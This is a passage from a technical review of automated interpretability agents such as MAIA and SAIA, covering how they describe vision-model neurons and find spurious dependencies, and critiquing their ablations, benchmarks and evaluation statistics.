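MAIA's win over MILAN is convincing, especially since MILAN had an advantage: the researchers took the concepts from the human annotations on which MILAN was trained. They also ran the predictive test on the synthetic neurons, and report that MAIA again beat MILAN and matched the experts.

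The 0.53 for MAIA against the experts is less informative. The researchers write that judges slightly preferred MAIA, and they report a margin of error of 0.001. But ten judges and 21 neurons give only about 210 choices, for which the usual formula gives a margin of about 0.07, so the result is compatible with no preference or a small preference for the experts. The comparisons with MILAN also point toward the experts. If each method had a fixed strength and judges chose in proportion to it, those results would imply that experts beat MAIA about 64% of the time. The mismatch may be chance, or it may arise because MAIA was compared with MILAN on all the neurons, while the comparisons involving experts covered only the quarter that the experts described.

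The forced choice also doesn't let judges answer "neither". In the paper's example, the correct answer is "tail" and the judges choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is better, but it is too narrow, since a tail need not be fluffy. For the neuron that responds to dogs only when a leash is present, "dogs" would beat "furry animals" even though it omits the leash, which is what makes the neuron interesting.

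A score of 0.73 can therefore arise in different ways. If MAIA's and MILAN's descriptions were equally wrong for half the neurons, judges would split evenly on those, and MAIA would need 96% of the choices on the other half to reach 0.73. MAIA could also reach 0.73 by describing every neuron correctly, if MILAN's descriptions were often nearly as good. A share near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because two methods can tie whether both are right or both are wrong. Asking judges to rate each description as correct, partly correct or wrong would have separated these cases.

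The paper also combines the three kinds of neuron into one score. Separate scores would have shown whether MAIA finds a polysemantic neuron's second concept and a conditional neuron's condition, the cases where experiments should help most.

The synthetic neurons cover only simple concepts, because Grounded DINO and SAM must be able to segment them. The researchers checked this by hand for every concept they used. The set excludes neurons that detect edges and neurons that respond to a shape shared by different objects, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the petals of a flower. A high score on the synthetic neurons is therefore little evidence that MAIA can describe either kind, and its weak results in the early layers of real networks suggest that it struggles with at least the edge detectors.

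### What produced the gain over MILAN

MAIA differs from MILAN in at least three ways, any of which could explain its higher scores. It runs experiments, uses GPT-4V as its backbone instead of a small captioning model from 2022, and has image tools that MILAN lacks. FIND's passive condition used the same backbone as its agent, but MILAN's scores here come from the original captioner.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the agent, help to separate these explanations. One version had only the exemplar tool and could not generate images. Another had only generated images and no exemplars. A third used DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers ran them on the neurons that the experts had described and scored them with the predictive test:

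| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues write that neither the version without generated images nor the one without exemplars matched the complete agent. The appendix gives the numbers but has no separate column for the complete agent. The middle column is probably the complete agent, because its values are almost the same as MAIA's on all 100 units, and the neutral averages for ResNet-152 and CLIP are identical. If so, the appendix has no numbers for the version without exemplars, and it is hard to judge how far that version fell short.

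The version with only exemplars is in effect a passive labeller with a strong backbone, because GPT-4V sees the same 15 images every time it calls the tool and cannot test a guess. On ResNet-152, the difference between this version's strong and neutral averages was 1.99, compared with 1.57 for MILAN and 2.23 for the middle column. On DINO, the differences were 1.85, 1.35 and 2.21 respectively. On both networks, the agent therefore achieved about three-fifths of the middle column's gain over MILAN without generating any images, and that part most likely came from the backbone.

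CLIP's encoder gave the opposite result. The difference was 0.44 with only exemplars, worse than MILAN's 1.05, and rose to 1.87 with generated images, so the whole gain depended on the agent testing its own images. The researchers don't explain why the networks differ. These shares of the gain are rough, because MILAN's averages cover 100 units per network and the ablations about 25, and the researchers give no margins of error.

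The exemplars-only version therefore supports the claim that generated images help, strongly on one network and modestly on the others, but it doesn't show whether the agent benefits from choosing its tests or just from seeing more pictures. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving GPT-4V the exemplars and generated images it had not requested, such as those from another neuron's run or from another run on the same neuron. Geng and colleagues later used a control of the second kind for text-based tasks and found that GPT-4o did better with its own queries. No ablation removed only the editing tool, so the contribution of controlled edits, the most distinctive part of MAIA's method, is also unknown.

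With DALL-E 3, the difference rose from 2.23 to 3.11 on ResNet-152 and from 1.87 to 2.44 on CLIP, but fell from 2.21 to 2.15 on DINO. The gains are larger than the one from adding Stable Diffusion images on ResNet-152, but the predictive test favours this version of the agent because DALL-E 3 also generates the test images. An agent that experimented with DALL-E 3 had already seen how the neuron responds to that generator's style, so its description may partly fit the generator. Scoring the same descriptions on photographs, as in the test with Mechanical Turk workers, would have shown how much of the improvement carries over.

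The researchers tried GPT-4V as a direct replacement for MILAN's captioner only in a separate experiment on removing misleading features from a classifier, where it did worse than MAIA. They did not score GPT-4V's neuron descriptions.

A later comparison from outside the group also found that good descriptions don't require experiments. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge how well descriptions match a neuron's activations across all images, including those that activate it only weakly. The best descriptions overall came from Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. It runs no experiments, and it outperformed the recent methods built on large language models, including MAIA.

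## Finding what a whole vision model relies on (2024 to 2025)

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for neurons in an image classifier that depend on misleading backgrounds, and for kinds of picture that a classifier handles badly. In 2025, three members of the MIT group and several new collaborators built SAIA, an agent that handles only questions like these about whole classifiers and tests its conclusion before reporting it.

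### Neurons that respond to the background

An image classifier can learn a shortcut. If most bulldogs in its training pictures stand in snow, it can learn to identify the breed by the snow, and it will then misjudge a bulldog on a beach. Researchers call the snow a spurious feature because it appears with the breed in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a dog a bulldog.

Rott Shaham and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, on Spawrious, a 2023 dataset of generated pictures of Labradors, Welsh corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. The dogs stand on a beach, in a desert, a muddy park, a jungle or snow. Each breed tends to appear with a particular background in the training pictures, but the pairings are different in the test pictures. The network classified 73.1% of the test pictures correctly.

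The network's final layer has 512 units, and its decision depends on a weighted sum of their activations. Some units respond to a breed and others to a background, so dropping the units that respond to backgrounds should make the network more robust. The researchers did this in three steps:

1. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each unit a weight, to 2,534 validation pictures with the same misleading pairings. An L1 penalty, which pushes weights to exactly zero, left only 50 units in use.
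2. MAIA investigated each of the 50 units in a separate run and labelled it "selective" or "spurious". A selective unit had to respond to one breed only, in a variety of surroundings. If in doubt, MAIA was to answer "spurious".
3. They fitted a new regression, without a penalty, to the same misleading pictures, using only the units that MAIA had labelled selective.

MAIA kept 22 units, and accuracy on the test pictures rose to 83.7%. It often generated images of all four dog breeds in different environments. When a unit's exemplars all had the same background, MAIA tested whether the background was activating the unit. The exemplars alone could not show this because they contain few dogs outside their usual backgrounds.

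The result means little without the controls:

| Units used | Number | Pictures used for fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, original network | 512 | Misleading pairings | 0.731 |
| Chosen by L1 | 50 | Misleading pairings | 0.779 |
| Chosen at random | 22 | Misleading pairings | 0.705 |
| Chosen by L1 | 22 | Misleading pairings | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | Misleading pairings | 0.837 |
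| Chosen by L1, penalty tuned | 147 | Balanced | 0.830 |
| Chosen by L1 | 22 | Balanced | 0.865 |

Using fewer units can help by itself, since a smaller model has less room for a shortcut. Cutting the units from 512 to 50 raised accuracy by almost five points before MAIA was used, so MAIA's improvement could have come from the number of units it kept rather than its choice of units. The researchers tested this directly with 100 random sets of units, which did worse than the original network. The 22 units chosen by L1 are a harder comparison, because L1 keeps the units that best predict the breed. But on misleading pictures, a unit that detects the background is also a good predictor, and L1 can't distinguish it from a unit that detects the dog. MAIA's choice did 8 points better than L1's with the same number of units.

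The balanced rows show what is possible with better data, namely small sets of 320 pictures in which the background does not predict the breed. MAIA closed about three-quarters of the gap between the 22 units that L1 chose from misleading data and the 22 it chose from balanced data. That is useful when nobody has balanced data, as will often happen when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Anyone who can collect 320 balanced pictures would do better with an ordinary regression.

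Some of the 8 points may come from how the models were fitted. The researchers refitted MAIA's 22 units without a penalty but tested the L1 model with its penalty still in place, which shrinks the weights. They also refitted the random sets without a penalty, which avoids this problem, but the random sets are the weaker control.

The setting also suited MAIA. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made the Spawrious pictures and MAIA's own generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its test pictures probably looked much like the network's training pictures. MAIA's prompt listed the breeds and backgrounds, though not which went together, and defined any dependence on something other than the dog as spurious. MAIA therefore needed to know what the classifier was supposed to use, which is much of what a person contributes by building a balanced dataset. The experiment also covers only one network.

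### Searching ImageNet classes for weak spots

In the other application, nobody told MAIA what the classifier's weakness might be. The subject model was again ResNet-152. Instead of a neuron's activation, the `System` class returned the network's probability for one ImageNet class. MAIA had to find settings where this probability was low even though the object was present, or a subset of the class that received higher probabilities. Its prompt suggested looking for biases related to gender, ethnicity, context and breed.

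Rott Shaham and colleagues present pictures and findings for a few classes, but they don't score the results or compare MAIA with another method. They call the experiment exploratory and write that it reveals only broad categories of failure. For some classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA found that the network behaved uniformly. It is a good sign that MAIA did not report a bias every time, but the finding depends on the pictures the generator makes. If the generator adds a flag to every flagpole, MAIA cannot discover that the classifier relies on the flag.

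The prompt was also poorly suited to finding pictures that the classifier handles badly. Low values identify those pictures, but the prompt kept the neuron experiments' instruction to update hypotheses only on higher activations.

### SAIA checks its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) turned this exploratory search into a method with a benchmark in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA) is built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The agent receives a target concept, such as "vase", and a model that scores pictures. It has to find an attribute, other than the vase itself, that the score depends on. For example, if a detector gives vases a high score mainly when they hold flowers, the answer is "flowers".

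SAIA starts with a hypothesis-testing stage that closely follows MAIA's loop of hypotheses and experiments, but Li and colleagues changed the tools. SAIA can reuse variables from earlier experiments and decides for itself what to display. It can also edit existing pictures, including the exemplars, whereas MAIA could only edit pictures that it had just generated. The documentation now includes an example with five pictures per prompt and an averaged score, and it omits the instruction to ignore low values. However, SAIA receives only a score and the original picture, without a highlighted region, so it has to work out from the scores alone which part mattered.

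MAIA would stop once it had reached a conclusion. SAIA goes on to a self-reflection stage:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should get high scores and ten for pictures that should get low scores. All 20 show the target object. The first ten include the attribute that SAIA has named, and the others leave it out. Everything else may vary.
2. Flux.1-dev, an open image generator from 2024, makes the pictures, and the subject model scores them.
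3. SAIA compares the average scores of the two groups. With $\bar{s}_{\text{high}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{low}}$ for the averages, the conclusion passes if the groups are far enough apart:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{high}} - \bar{s}_{\text{low}} \ge \tau$$

4. If the conclusion passes, SAIA reports it. If it fails, SAIA analyses the pictures, writes new hypotheses and returns to the hypothesis-testing stage.

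Li and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ by experiment. The procedure needs no correct answer, so it also works on models whose weaknesses are unknown. If SAIA reaches its limit of ten rounds, it returns the conclusion that best matched the model's behaviour, but most runs end after two to four rounds. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

For the analysis in step 4, the prompt presents the failed conclusion as the hypothesis of "a fellow scientist". SAIA receives ten exemplars and the 20 generated pictures with their prompts and scores. It has to group all the high-scoring pictures together, whichever set they came from, and find what they share. This wording makes the agent look at pictures that scored high when they should have scored low, which could reveal a better explanation. Neither MAIA nor the AIA had this step.

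A 2025 workshop poster by Li and colleagues shows the procedure on a suit detector. SAIA first tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. In the self-evaluation, some pictures of suits in offices got low scores and some pictures of suits elsewhere got high ones. SAIA then tested suits seen at a 45-degree angle, compared men with women, and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. Three of the pictures predicted to score high now got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and three predicted to score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17. The benchmark contains a suit detector that scores suits higher on men, so the revised conclusion appears to be correct.

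The mistake was understandable, because pictures of people in suits at the office tend to show men, just as the bow-tie unit's exemplars all showed dogs.

SAIA sometimes replaces its first conclusion with a narrower one. It first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. But the highest-scoring pictures showed a child playing with the bear, while classrooms without people scored only moderately, so SAIA changed its conclusion to "child interaction".

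### Detectors with a planted weakness

To test whether such conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors, each with a weakness they had chosen. Every detector combines two existing models. Grounding DINO, the object detector also used in MAIA's synthetic neurons, looks for the target object, and a second model then checks whether the attribute is present. For most attributes, the second model is SigLIP, which measures how well a picture fits a phrase such as "a red bus". For age and gender, it is FairFace, a face classifier.

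Write $O(x)$ for the object detector's score on picture $x$. The finished detector returns

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is missing} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the weakness is. The paper's main text contradicts itself about $\alpha$. It first describes $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the score, which would make a high $\alpha$ a weak reliance, and then describes higher values as stronger reliance. The formula above, from Li and colleagues' poster, agrees with the second description. So does a test in the paper's appendix, where the detectors' accuracy drops by less than five points for values up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. One line in that appendix gives $\alpha = 1$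 as "no discount", probably a slip for 0.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA at $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If a detector that relies on beaches gives a bird on a beach a score of 0.8, the same bird in a city gets 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is in the range the detector returns for pictures with no bird. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it gets 0.4, and an agent could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation between pictures.

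The weaknesses fall into four groups:

| The detector relies on | Examples | Detectors listed |
|---|---|---|
| The object's colour or material | Red buses, wooden tables, ceramic vases | 31 |
| The object's setting or state | Birds on a beach, analog clocks, vases with flowers | 40 |
| The gender or age of the person with it | Suits on men, glasses on older people | 30 |
| The reverse of such an association | Suits on women, glasses on younger people | 30 |

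The appendix lists 131 detectors in total, one more than the paper reports. The paper's count of 18 kinds of reliance matches these lists if each colour, material, setting, gender and age group counts as a separate kind and the reversed associations do not.

Li and colleagues call the detectors in the last row counterfactual, because such associations are rare in real data. They wanted to know whether SAIA finds what a detector relies on or repeats familiar stereotypes. Some of these detectors are better tests than others. A suit detector that prefers women goes against what a language model would guess, but the list also includes a man with a book, which is not unusual.

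Nearly half of the listed detectors concern gender or age, and SAIA is prompted to look for demographic biases, including those involving race, gender and age. The prompt also covers settings, and its sample answers include a classifier that prefers white dogs and one that prefers surfboards on a beach. These hints make the search much smaller than it would be for an unknown weakness in a real model, which may depend on something the prompt doesn't mention. If the MAIA-style agent had the same prompt, the hints don't explain SAIA's lead, but they probably raise both agents' scores.

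### Scores by round

Li and colleagues graded the conclusions with a predictive test, which they call the predictiveness score. They generate ten pictures that a description says should get high scores and ten that it says should get low ones. They then sort the detector's actual scores into high and low with a cut-off. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted group for picture $i$ and $y_i$ the actual one, the score is the share of correct predictions:

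$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Guessing gives 0.5 on average. They compared SAIA with four alternatives:

- a MILAN-style method, which describes the highest-scoring images and runs no experiments;
- a MAIA-style agent, which has SAIA's tools and backbone but stops at its first conclusion;
- an ensemble of ten independent MAIA-style agents, from which they keep the description with the best predictiveness score;
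- the true description of the planted weakness, which serves as an upper limit.

SAIA's average score rose steadily over the rounds at both strengths and came close to that of the true description. It ended well above the MILAN-style method, the single agent and the ensemble. Scores were lower at $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout. Li and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't tabulate them, so the size of the lead is hard to state exactly. In the appendix, the agent's self-evaluation scores show the same rise for each type of attribute: gender, age, colour, state and setting. With the weaker reliance, the scores fluctuated in early rounds and took more rounds to settle.

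The curves run to round ten, but many runs stopped after two to four rounds, and the paper does not explain how the curves account for them. If a finished run keeps its final score, changes in the later part of each curve come only from the minority of detectors that were difficult for SAIA.

SAIA scored lower on the counterfactual detectors than on those with familiar associations, although its scores on both improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the backbone's biases, which may limit its hypotheses and steer it toward the expected answer. The image generator probably contributes too. They report that it almost always draws a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". An agent studying a tie detector that scores women higher would therefore get mostly low scores and few pictures that could explain them.

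The SAIA evaluation also used the same kind of forced choice as MAIA's, with GPT-4 as the judge, and repeated each comparison ten times. At $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 modestly preferred SAIA's conclusions, choosing them 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline.

The three results are surprisingly similar. SAIA won about as often against the MILAN-style method, which runs no experiments, as against an agent with SAIA's full set of tools. Running experiments without a final check may therefore have gotten little closer to the truth than reading the exemplars alone. That inference is uncertain because each baseline was compared only with SAIA, not with the other baselines. MAIA beat MILAN more clearly on synthetic neurons, perhaps partly because that comparison used the 2022 MILAN captioner.

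### How close the check is to the final score

SAIA's self-evaluation and the predictiveness score are almost the same test. In both, a language model turns the description into ten prompts for high scores and ten for low ones, an image generator produces the images, and the detector scores them. SAIA revises its description until it does well on one version of the test, and Li and colleagues then grade it on another. SAIA would therefore probably score higher than the baselines even if its descriptions were no more accurate.

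The paper's appendix lists DALL-E 3 as the generator for the evaluation, whereas SAIA's check uses Flux.1-dev. The final score also counts correct predictions, whereas SAIA compares averages. These differences reduce the risk that a description fits the quirks of one generator, but they do not help if a wrong description can pass both the check and the evaluation.

For example, a suit detector might rely on men, while SAIA concludes that it relies on "men in offices". The high-scoring set shows men in offices, and its pictures score about 0.8. If the prompt writer drops both conditions for the other set and asks for women outdoors, those pictures score about 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The description passes easily, although offices don't affect the detector's score. It would fail only if the second set included men outdoors. Li and colleagues instruct the prompt writer to test one possible bias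 per picture, which makes pictures of men outdoors more likely but does not guarantee them.

An agent can reasonably optimise a predictive test, since it ought to check its predictions, and a description that predicts new pictures better is usually a better description. SAIA's gain should be judged by how much of it remains on measures that SAIA did not optimise.

The ensemble of ten agents is a useful control because it also selects its best answer by predictiveness score. Choosing the best of ten raises the score even when the descriptions are no better. Ten worthless descriptions, each tested on 20 pictures and right half the time on average, would produce a best score of about 0.67. This would favour the ensemble if the reported score came from the pictures used for choosing, yet SAIA still did better. Picking the luckiest of several attempts therefore doesn't explain SAIA's lead. Unlike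 the ensemble, SAIA has the result of each failed attempt.

But the ensemble doesn't show which part of that feedback matters. After a failed check, SAIA has 20 new pictures with scores, a warning that it was wrong, and another round of experiments. The researchers did not test a MAIA-style agent that had to keep experimenting for just as long without self-evaluation. That control would have shown whether the check itself matters or whether SAIA only benefits from collecting more evidence.

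For the 130 detectors, the forced choice is the best evidence that SAIA's conclusions became more accurate as well as more predictive, because GPT-4 compared them with the truth and SAIA never saw the results. The gain on this test is much smaller than the predictiveness curves might suggest. The benchmark would also allow a simpler measure, the share of detectors for which SAIA named the planted attribute, but Li and colleagues report such counts only for ten extra detectors.

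### Two attributes at once

Each of the ten extra detectors depends on two attributes. Li and colleagues made five pairs of attributes, such as wooden benches with beaches, red buses with cities, and ties on men with offices. From each pair they built one detector that needs both attributes (AND) and one that needs at least one (OR).

| Detectors | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
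|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five AND | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Five AND | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Five OR | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Five OR | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The AND result is the clearest sign that self-evaluation improves the answers. Even with five detectors, a difference as large as four against none would occur only about one time in 20 if the agents were equally good. The check helps by exposing incomplete conclusions. Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector relies on wood, when it needs both wood and a beach. Most of the ten wooden benches in the set expected to score high will be in parks or gardens, so they will get low scores. Those scores show that the conclusion is wrong, and a high score for any wooden bench on a beach suggests what is missing.

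The same check helps little with the OR detectors. If the detector accepts either wood or a beach, the conclusion "wooden benches" produces ten pictures with high scores. The other set shows metal or stone benches, few of them on beaches, and gets low scores. The conclusion therefore passes, and SAIA stops without finding the beach condition. Li and colleagues also think that stopping after one attribute is the likely cause, and they suggest a search that branches out to look for more.

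That doesn't explain the three OR detectors on which SAIA found neither attribute. SAIA concluded that the bench detector scored traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings higher, presumably because such benches are often wooden. OR detectors may also be difficult because they give the agent few low scores to compare with high ones. Most pictures of buses show a city, for example, so a detector that accepts red buses or cities will rarely give a bus a low score.

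A neuron that responds to two unrelated things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, has the same structure as the OR detectors. The result therefore suggests that a check based on predicted high and low scores will also miss the neuron's second concept, although SAIA was not tested on neurons.

### When the image generator fails

An agent that depends on generated pictures can be misled by bad ones, which was a common problem for MAIA. In one of two tests of SAIA's resistance to this, Li and colleagues replaced its prompt with an empty one in half of its calls to the generator, so those calls returned pictures unrelated to its request. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures. Often it edited an exemplar to get the picture it needed.

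This is encouraging, but a random picture is an easy fault to notice. MAIA's problems were subtler, such as an editor leaving the bow tie in place while the agent proceeds as if it were gone. The experiment doesn't show how often SAIA would detect faults like that.

The other experiment used a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. Whenever SAIA asked for "a person", the researchers replaced the phrase with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the correct reliance at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. Without women in the pictures, every tie got a high score, so the scores gave no sign that gender mattered. The experiment tested only one detector, and its reliance matched a familiar stereotype, so SAIA could have guessed it. A detector that relies on women would have been a harder test.

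Li and colleagues also measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were, which is relevant to the narrow search that hampered the AIA. They encoded the hypotheses as vectors with CLIP and averaged the similarity between every pair for the same detector. The average was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the true descriptions of all 130 detectors, so SAIA's guesses about one detector were at least as varied as the correct answers for many different objects. SAIA was therefore not just rewording one idea, though its hypotheses could still have missed the correct description.

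### CLIP and YOLOv8

Finally, Li and colleagues applied SAIA to two widely used models in which they had not planted anything. One was the vision transformer version of CLIP's image encoder, which they turned into a detector by measuring the similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". The other was YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving.

SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. Li and colleagues write that nobody had reported these dependencies before.

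Since the true answers are unknown, the researchers used SAIA's conclusions to select real images that had the attribute in question and others that lacked it, and compared the models' average scores. Each cell below gives the average with the attribute, then without it:

| Model and concept | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
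| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference has the predicted direction in all ten comparisons, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support, but the evidence is uneven. On real images the gap is 0.01 for wine glasses and 0.02 for teachers, and the paper gives neither the number of images nor the spread of the scores. CLIP similarities usually fall in a narrow range, so a small gap might still matter, but these figures are not enough to tell. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores shown with the example pictures, which makes the effect look larger. On the poster, the scores for teachers run from 1.0 down to 0.02.

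The results for YOLOv8 are much stronger. Pedestrians who fit SAIA's description averaged 0.49 on real images and those who did not averaged 0.07, a gap that could decide whether the detector reports a person. But the comparison uses selected photographs rather than edited ones, and people on crosswalks may also be nearer the camera, larger in the picture or less hidden by parked cars than people elsewhere. Replacing the crosswalk with plain road in the same photograph would show how much of the gap is due to the crosswalk. SAIA's description on the poster also covers more than crosswalks. It refers to people walking, seen from the side, at urban crossings, and the averages don't show which of these features YOLOv8 needs.

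Whether such a dependency is a defect depends on how the model is used. A classroom is often the best evidence in a picture that a person is a teacher, and a model that ignored it would recognise fewer teachers. But a car that detects people mainly on crosswalks is dangerous to anyone who crosses elsewhere. SAIA only describes the dependency, and Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge whether it is a defect.

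## Checking vision descriptions by other means (2023 to 2026)

Most of the scores for MAIA and SAIA come from a chain of closely related models. In MAIA's predictive test, GPT-4V wrote the description, GPT-4 then wrote and sorted the prompts, and DALL-E 3 drew the pictures. SAIA's self-evaluation links a language model and an image generator in the same way. These models were trained on overlapping text and pictures, so they may make the same mistakes. A shared mistake would affect the experiments, the test pictures and sometimes the verdict, and it would not show up in the scores.

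Suppose that a unit responds to shirt collars, and that image generators almost always include a collared shirt when they draw a bow tie. An agent that tests "a child in a bow tie" and "a singer in a bow tie" gets high activations and concludes that the unit detects bow ties. When the evaluator asks a generator for more bow ties, the new images also contain collars and activate the unit, so the wrong description passes. SAIA's image generator had a similar bias, towards men in ties.

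The objection has limits because the activations come from the subject model, which the other models don't control. A description of something that leaves the unit inactive will still fail. A shared blind spot can let a wrong description pass only if the description's pictures happen to contain the right feature. MAIA also beat MILAN when people judged the descriptions on real photographs, although that test was small and lenient.

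### Two ways for a description to be wrong

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, using a stricter standard. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. An explanation could therefore fail by covering text that doesn't activate the neuron or by missing text that does. Even the highest-scoring explanations contained many such errors. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no causal effect on the rest of the model.

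Later checks on vision descriptions have concentrated on what excites a neuron. *CoSy*, a 2024 scoring method, generates pictures from a description and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does, so a useless description gets about 0.5. The method can compare descriptions from any source, but it only tests whether things that fit the description excite the neuron, not whether the description leaves out other things that do.

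Human studies have usually had the opposite gap. Raters see the neuron's exemplars and judge whether the description fits them, which shows nothing about other pictures that fit the description. The imaginary bow-tie unit, whose exemplars all show dogs in bow ties, illustrates what each test can catch:

| Description | Do the exemplars fit it? | Do generated pictures of it excite the unit? |
|---|---|---|
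| "Animals" | Yes | Mostly not |
| "Dogs in bow ties" | Yes | Yes |
| "Bow ties" | Yes | Yes |

The description "dogs in bow ties" passes both tests. A photograph of a waiter in a bow tie would count against it, because the unit responds to the bow tie even though the picture contains no dog. Testing the description on a whole photo collection can therefore reveal the error if the collection includes such a picture. Photographs avoid the generator's blind spots, but the test is then limited by what the collection contains.

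### 1,000 descriptions and 720 dollars

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested neuron descriptions over all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a description and 15 photographs at a time, without the neuron's activations, and marked the photographs that contained the described concept. A description's score is the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all the photographs.

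Paying three workers to rate every photograph would cost about $600 per description. The study covered five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, or 1,000 descriptions, so rating every photograph for all of them would have cost about $600,000. Rating a random sample of photographs is cheaper but uninformative when the concept is rare. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs show a bow tie, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none, and the correlation then can't be estimated.

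The solution was importance sampling, which means drawing the informative photographs more often and then correcting for having done so. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's activation on photograph $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$, so a photograph with an average activation contributes almost nothing to it, whatever it shows. The ideal sample would favour photographs for which the product is large. The workers' answers are not available in advance, so the researchers used SigLIP, the model that measures how well a picture fits a phrase, to supply a rough guess $\bar s_i$. They drew each photograph with a probability $q_i$ roughly proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar s_i|$, plus a small constant so that any photograph could appear. The estimate from a sample $S$ of the $N$ photographs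 is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i \bar c_i$$

If the scheme makes a photograph 100 times as likely to appear as under random sampling, the formula divides its contribution by 100 so that the choice of photographs doesn't inflate the score. In tests on neurons with known concepts, the method needed about one-thirtieth as many photographs as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

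The workers also answered wrongly about 13% of the time, which would produce some 6,500 false sightings of a concept that appears in only 50 photographs. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. If two workers both tick a photograph, the probability that the concept is there rises to only 31% from a prior of 1%, but to 98% from a SigLIP prior of 50%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

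Together the two savings cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The final design used 90 photographs and two workers per description, at 72 cents each, for a total of $720. Oikarinen and colleagues put the cost of reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and simpler ways of combining answers at $108,000.

### Where MAIA ranked

One of the five methods was an agent, MAIA, which the researchers ran on GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4V. Two of the others will be unfamiliar. INVERT picks the ImageNet class or broader category that best separates high activations from low ones, and Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the highest-activating images without running experiments. The networks were ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers scored every method twice, once with the same 1% prior for every photograph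 and once with SigLIP's estimates as priors:

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, 1% prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.124 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
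| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

MAIA came last on ResNet-50 and third on the transformer. Its third place overall means little, because the last three averages lie within 0.005 of each other and the standard errors are between 0.006 and 0.022. All the scores are low. A description either applies to a photograph or doesn't, so it can't reflect degrees of activation, and errors by the workers lower the correlation further.

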